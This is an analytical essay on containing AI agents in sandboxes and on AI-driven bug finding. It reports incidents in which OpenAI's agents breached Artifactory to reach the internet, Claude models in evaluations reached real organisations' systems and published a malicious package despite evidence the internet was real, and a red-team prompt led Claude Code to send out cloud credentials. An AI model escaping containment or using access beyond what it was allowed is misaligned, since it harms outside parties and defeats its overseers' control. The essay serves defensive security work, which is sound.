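For high-risk work, OpenAI now uses two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines, so a program that defeats the first must also get past the second. These workloads are not allowed any direct or indirect route to the internet. If a task needs web content, the agent can get it only from a service that supplies stored copies. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach, and preventing those services from changing their own network limits.

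Most of these measures reduce what an agent can touch, and none requires a flawless package server. The layers also need to be independent of each other. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of containing a usable flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both layers have one. That chance stays close to 10% if both layers run the same proxy software, because a single flaw may open both.

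OpenAI has also added a system that monitors its models' reasoning. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company already had several warnings between May and July, so more alerts will help only if someone with the authority to stop a test acts on them. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

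### Evaluation environments with the internet left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Claude reached the internet from an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and gained access to a real organisation's systems.

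A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the other company had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to defeat any containment software. Both companies believed the models had no internet access, and Anthropic had told the models so. In one incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests live, could have revealed the problem sooner.

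A fourth incident surfaced in August, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic says its first review used an AI agent to search for relevant runs, and the search missed a set of them. The fourth incident dated from January 2026, so an open connection had gone unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner.

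Anthropic initially thought the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that they had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. One model stopped when it recognised a real target, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the situation. Operators therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that its sandbox is open and stay inside it.

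Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports no case in the company's own recent tests in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach something outside. Models did exploit various misconfigurations, but none of these compromised an outside system. These results come from automated monitors, and an automated search had already missed one incident. Still, like the incidents at Irregular, they point to mistakes in setup more than to flaws in the sandbox's code.

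The company concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and begun asking its models to look for weaknesses in the virtualisation software. A new classifier blocks attempts to escape as they happen. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to several practices:

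- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and its only outside connection is to the model's own service, with the access keys kept elsewhere.
- Someone verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- The model itself first searches for ways out, under close supervision and without internet access.
- The partner confirms that each task is solvable in principle.

The last requirement matters for containment because agents that cannot finish a task look for other routes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes on Artifactory.

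Sometimes a sandbox lacks a necessary limit. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. Claude sent the user's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and contained nothing abnormal for the model to detect.

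### Does the record support Anthropic's advice?

Anthropic advises other developers to "be wary of custom components" because established ones have withstood more attack. The flaws in its own products largely support this advice. Of the Claude Code and Cowork flaws described above, nine were in code or rules that Anthropic wrote, and none were in a hypervisor, gVisor or seccomp. The one established component with a flaw was the kernel in Cowork's virtual machine, and that flaw did so much damage only because of how Anthropic had shared the disk.

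But a hypervisor and a proxy do different jobs, so comparing components with similar jobs is fairer. Among the programs that controlled network access, the custom proxies in Cowork and Claude Code failed, but so did Artifactory, which thousands of people outside OpenAI had used and JFrog had been fixing for years. In this small sample, the difficulty of the job explains the failures at least as well as the age of the code.

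Outside researchers or the companies' own staff reported the flaws in custom code, and the published accounts describe no criminal use of them. The real break-ins followed from an established package server and an open internet connection. But this comparison is unfair to Artifactory, which faced models that OpenAI had told to exploit software, with safeguards reduced. JFrog puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million hours on AI chips. Nobody has reported an attack on that scale against Claude Code's network filter, which might have done no better.

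Anthropic was also judging its own systems. It had little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own code, so its admissions are credible. Its praise for the standard components is weaker evidence, because it is based only on the flaws that people had found and reported by May 2026. The developer Simon Willison (2026), who called the account "fantastic", complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He thereby identifies a bias in the whole record, since companies that publish their failures look worse than those that don't.

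Artifactory's failure is consistent with the advice if "battle-tested" means tested in the same role. OpenAI was using Artifactory, a package server, as the only barrier between a hostile program and the internet. OpenAI said it did this to allow package installation while reducing direct outside access, and to make the system more reliable.

A small custom server that could only fetch approved packages from fixed addresses might have served OpenAI better. It would have had no uploads, plugins or tokens to renew, all of which agents used in Artifactory. It could still have contained a mistake like the one in Claude Code's filter, where two programs interpreted the same hostname differently. Alternatively, OpenAI could have kept an established server, loaded it with approved packages in advance and disconnected it from the internet. Agents would then have gained far less by exploiting a flaw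 in the server, though they could still have used the server to pass notes.

Anthropic itself kept writing custom components, and repaired Cowork's custom proxy by writing another one. Its advice is more useful for deciding where reviewers should spend their time than as a reason to install the best-known product. Judging by the record, they should spend some of that time on established software used in an unfamiliar role, and on checking that the finished sandbox is closed.

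### Failures by cause

The table groups the main failures by their most important cause. The Cowork escape has its own group because it needed both a kernel flaw and a poor design decision. Durations end at the fix or discovery where the dates are public.

| Main cause | Component | What went wrong | Duration or date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom code | Cowork's egress proxy | The rule allowed every use of an approved service | Disclosed by May 2026 | New proxy that also checks the token |
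| Custom code | Claude Code's network filter | "Block everything" meant "allow everything" | 37 days | Software update |
| Custom code | Claude Code's network filter | It read some hostnames differently from the operating system | 162 days | Software update |
| Custom code | Claude Code's rules for bubblewrap | A missing settings file had no protection | Until version 2.1.2 | Software update |
| Custom code | Claude Code's startup | It acted on project settings before asking for trust | Reports from mid-2025 to January 2026 | It now waits for the user's answer |
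| Custom code | Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity | Trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on what the agent wrote | Disclosed in July 2026 | Fixes from Cursor and OpenAI; Google left two flaws unpatched |
| Custom and established code | Cowork's virtual machine | A kernel flaw exposed a shared disk | Disclosed in July 2026 | Cloud execution by default |
| Established code | Artifactory at OpenAI | Unknown flaws gave agents internet access and administrator rights | May to July 2026 | Removed; virtual machines and two network layers required |
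| Established code | Linux kernel at OpenAI | A publicly known flaw let agents leave a container | 19 July 2026 | Cluster rebuilt |
| Misconfiguration | Artifactory credentials at OpenAI | All agents shared one credential that could store files | May to July 2026 | Shared credential removed |
| Misconfiguration | Irregular's test environments | The internet connection was open | January to July 2026 | Checks before every evaluation |
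| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's own test sandboxes | Various setup errors | Reported in August 2026 | Repairs under way |

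## Do AI bug-finders favour small code or established code?

Artifactory had been used and repaired for years, yet OpenAI's agents found flaws in it that nobody had reported. The value of a long track record depends on who attacked the code. Human attackers have limited time and tend to look where they have found flaws before. An AI model can read every file in a program, and anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies at once.

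Suppose an old program contains ten flaws, and people have a 2% chance of finding each one per year. After ten years, about eight are left. People now find one roughly every six years, so the program looks almost clean. If AI raises the yearly chance to 50%, about four of the eight will be found in the next year, although the code is no worse than before.

### Old flaws in heavily reviewed code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple search. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then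 checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The oldest flaw they describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, despite the project's long focus on security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections. The code failed to check one end of a range of numbers, and an arithmetic overflow could then make two contradictory conditions true at once. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed.

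Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. Researchers have written whole papers about how to fuzz it. The underlying mistake dated from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily exploit this flaw, which makes its long survival less alarming.

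The finding most relevant to containing AI agents was a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. It let a hostile guest write into the memory of the monitor's own process on the host. The error was in a section where the programmers had turned off the language's checks. The model could not turn the flaw into a working escape. Carlini and colleagues withheld the monitor's name because the flaw had not yet been fixed, so readers can't tell whether the monitor was small or large.

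Mythos Preview also made flaws easier to exploit. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Developers often postpone fixing a flaw because nobody knows how to exploit it, which is now a weaker reason to wait.

Later models went further. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardened simulated network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in.

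### How many flaws were left?

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. If the second rate holds for all 6,202, the scan found nearly 3,900 severe flaws.

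In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier is suspicious of these results, objecting that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic says few flaws had been patched because most of the usual 90-day period for private repair remained. The later results from Firefox and curl are easier to check because the projects themselves published them.

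Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20–30 a month in 2025. Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. Firefox has several layers of protection, so even a high-severity flaw usually wasn't enough on its own to take over the browser. Mozilla says there are still more flaws to find.

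curl looked much cleaner at first. In May, Stenberg (2026) received the results of a Mythos scan of 178,000 lines. It listed five vulnerabilities, of which curl's maintainers confirmed only one, with low severity, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. That was about 0.006 per thousand lines.

But on 15 September a researcher using Anthropic's scanning service reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, a memory error that could, under unlikely conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. Unless the flaw entered the code after May, the first scan missed it. Another company, Aisle, found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year. Of the 45 reports Anthropic's service sent in November, the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. This is a hopeful sign that serious flaws in curl are becoming harder to find, but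 the September flaw is a reason not to trust any single scan.

The increase extended beyond these projects. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted severe CVEs from 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly record before the Mythos announcement was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, roughly five times the old record. Epoch AI notes that more people may also have been looking, and the organisations may revise their severity ratings later. The figures do not cover private code.

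### Established code may get cleaned first

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and one repair to a shared component protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic has searched over 1,000 open-source projects, and several groups are paying to search curl. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's repair effort. Outsiders are unlikely to do this work for one company's private proxy. If a program has a limited number of flaws and developers add few new ones, the surge in reports is a sign that the program is becoming safer.

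Defences built in response to human attackers can also stop AI. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with templates that the browser's privileged code uses for its objects. Mozilla responded by locking the templates instead of fixing each case. AI models searching for escapes later tried the same approach many times, according to the logs, and the locked templates blocked them. This is better evidence for battle-tested code than a low count of known flaws, because it shows a specific defence working against a new kind of attacker.

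Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. That condition is often hard to meet. By 22 May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. An attacker with a similar model could find some of the same flaws before they are patched.

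The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued both that AI helps attackers more and that defenders will keep an advantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, warned that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. The NCSC's annual report in November said defenders would keep a "structural advantage" because they control the systems and can change them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that by then software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, with more than a thousand fixed in the Linux kernel in one month, but experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks.

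### A small program can be searched before use

The cost of the OpenBSD search suggests roughly how thoroughly an operator could search a small program. A thousand runs cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each. If the 2,000-line proxy from earlier sections consists of ten 200-line files, a thousand runs would allow 100 runs per file. A 300,000-line tool with files of the same size has 1,500 files, so the same budget would not cover one run per file. Runs might also cost less on a small program, since the model has less surrounding code to process.

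The operator can do all this before the agent uses the proxy. There is no public announcement and no period in which other installations remain unpatched. A short program also usually has fewer flaws to begin with.

Searching the imported libraries as well would be more expensive. Another 30,000 lines would add 150 files, and 100 runs on each could cost up to $300,000, so most operators would rely on searches done by others. Even libraries built for security can contain serious flaws. wolfSSL is a cryptographic library used by billions of devices, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let an attacker forge a website's certificate. The wolfSSL developers have fixed it.

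An attacker can search the small program for bugs as thoroughly as its operator can. Keeping the source code private gives some protection, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could also work out how to exploit closed-source programs. The operator's advantage is being able to search first, and they lose it if they skip the search or don't fix the bugs they find.

Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, used AI to search its own code and found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity. Its staff considered the AI's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Those systems are far larger than a single proxy, but the result shows that private code can contain many serious flaws and that its owner can find them without waiting for outsiders.

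### What does a clean AI review prove?

If an AI model finds no flaws in a small program, the program may have none or the model may have missed them. To judge how likely each explanation is, an operator needs to know the model's miss rate on similar code. A good way to measure that rate would be to plant known flaws in small proxies and count how many the model misses.

A test on real software and hardware gives a rough substitute. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none in the hardest category. The model had to discover previously unknown flaws and achieve a security goal, which is harder than pointing out a suspicious line. But each challenge also gave it a definite target, while a reviewer doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

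The next table treats these success rates as the chance of finding a vulnerability in the 2,000-line proxy. It starts from the 14% chance of at least one vulnerability in the earlier worked example, and assumes for simplicity that there is at most one.

| Chance that a review finds the vulnerability | Chance it is still there after one clean review | After five independent clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
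| 63% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 0% | 14% | 14% |

One review that finds no flaws is therefore modest evidence that the code has none, and repeating the review helps only with flaws that the model has some chance of finding. Five runs of the same model are also unlikely to be independent, just as five human reviewers may share a gap in their knowledge.

Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to search Firefox 148 for flaws, and Mythos Preview then found more than ten times as many in Firefox 150. If most of those flaws were already in version 148, Opus 4.6 had missed far more than it found. Mozilla had also improved its search system in the meantime, so the increase wasn't all due to the newer model. Still, if an older model finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that the code is safe from an attacker with a newer one. An operator should repeat the review whenever a much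 stronger model appears, which is practical for 2,000 lines.

These successes also come from looking for flaws that are easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. A proxy that accepts the wrong hostname keeps running without crashing, so finding the flaw requires knowing what the proxy should have refused. The operator can supply a written rule and ask the model to search for any request that breaks it, or have AI prove that the code follows the rule. Both methods depend on the rule being right.

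AI can find flaws in rule-based checks when the boundary is clear. One of the Firefox reports describes an escape from a sandbox for third-party libraries, caused by a gap in the code that checks values leaving the sandbox. An operator's custom code also often checks what crosses a boundary. A review of that code should therefore include the programs on both sides, even if they are much larger.

### Patching in public

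When a flaw in established code becomes public, every operator has to install the fix before attackers use the flaw. The PHP emergency of October 2026 shows how little time they can have. PHP, a programming language, runs on about 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let someone without an account run code on a server.

Both flaws were more than ten years old. An outside audit flagged one of them in 2024, but the repair stalled (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's wide use had helped to reveal the flaw but also made it harder to repair, because some possible repairs could have broken existing programs or required changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code, and only a few developers understood that part of PHP well enough to fix it.

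The security company Calif then used AI to build working attacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026). A review by AI companies raised the alarm in August. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first known attempts on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that widespread activity began soon after the release. The first reported attacks on the critical Artifactory flaw had come four days after its fix.

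Some operators lost time before they could install the PHP fix. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The feared mass break-ins largely didn't happen, and Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asks whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of break-ins doesn't show that the danger was small, because the quick shutdowns and repairs may have helped keep it low.

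AI helps attackers turn published fixes into attacks, though two cases can't establish how fast attackers usually act. Mythos Preview could build attacks from fixes that many users had not yet installed. Honest researchers also make repairs more urgent. Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, many people use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC advised organisations in December to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours.

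Some projects also have to discuss flaws in public before they release a version that fixes them. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities openly because its maintainers were overwhelmed. They admit that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An operator who relies on curl can follow these discussions and apply a fix early, but that takes more work than waiting for updates.

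Custom code avoids this race because nobody publishes its flaws. Its owner can also change it without breaking thousands of other programs. In the first three weeks of a security service for Anthropic's business customers, Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source repairs largely because the companies were fixing their own code. The two groups of flaws may have differed in severity, but waiting for outside maintainers did delay the open-source repairs.

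The drawback of a custom proxy is that nobody outside will warn its owner about mistakes. The AI agent behind the proxy can examine it for as long as the agent runs, and doesn't need a public report to find a mistake. An operator who writes custom enforcement code therefore has to search for the mistakes that strangers would look for in a public project, and needs someone who can fix the code at short notice.

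### When AI also wrote the code

Many operators now have AI write their custom code, so defect rates for human programmers may not apply. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models 80 programming tasks that could easily lead to vulnerabilities, and 45% of the solutions contained one. *BaxBench* (Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested models on server programs, which are closer to a proxy, and found successful attacks against about half of the programs that otherwise worked correctly.

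Coding agents also did badly on changes to real projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 200 tasks in which human programmers had originally introduced a vulnerability. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. People had already got these tasks wrong, so the result doesn't show that the agent was worse than a human programmer.

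All three tests used tasks with a known security risk, and their figures are shares of tasks, not defects per thousand lines, so they don't fit into the earlier calculation for the 2,000-line proxy. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026, which are probably better at avoiding common mistakes. The safest conclusion is that AI-written enforcement code should be reviewed as carefully as code from an unknown contractor.

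AI also makes it easy to write more code than anyone will read. In November 2026 someone published a Rust version of curl that AI agents had written in about three weeks for $8,600. Stenberg counted 340,000 lines of Rust, compared with 185,000 lines of C in the original. During those weeks curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs, and the rewrite had none of those fixes.

An operator who asks AI for a simple egress proxy may receive several thousand lines of code, with options nobody requested. The operator can set a length limit and have the model remove every feature the agent doesn't need before the review. A different model should then search the code for bugs, because a model that got a rule wrong while writing the code may get it wrong again while checking.
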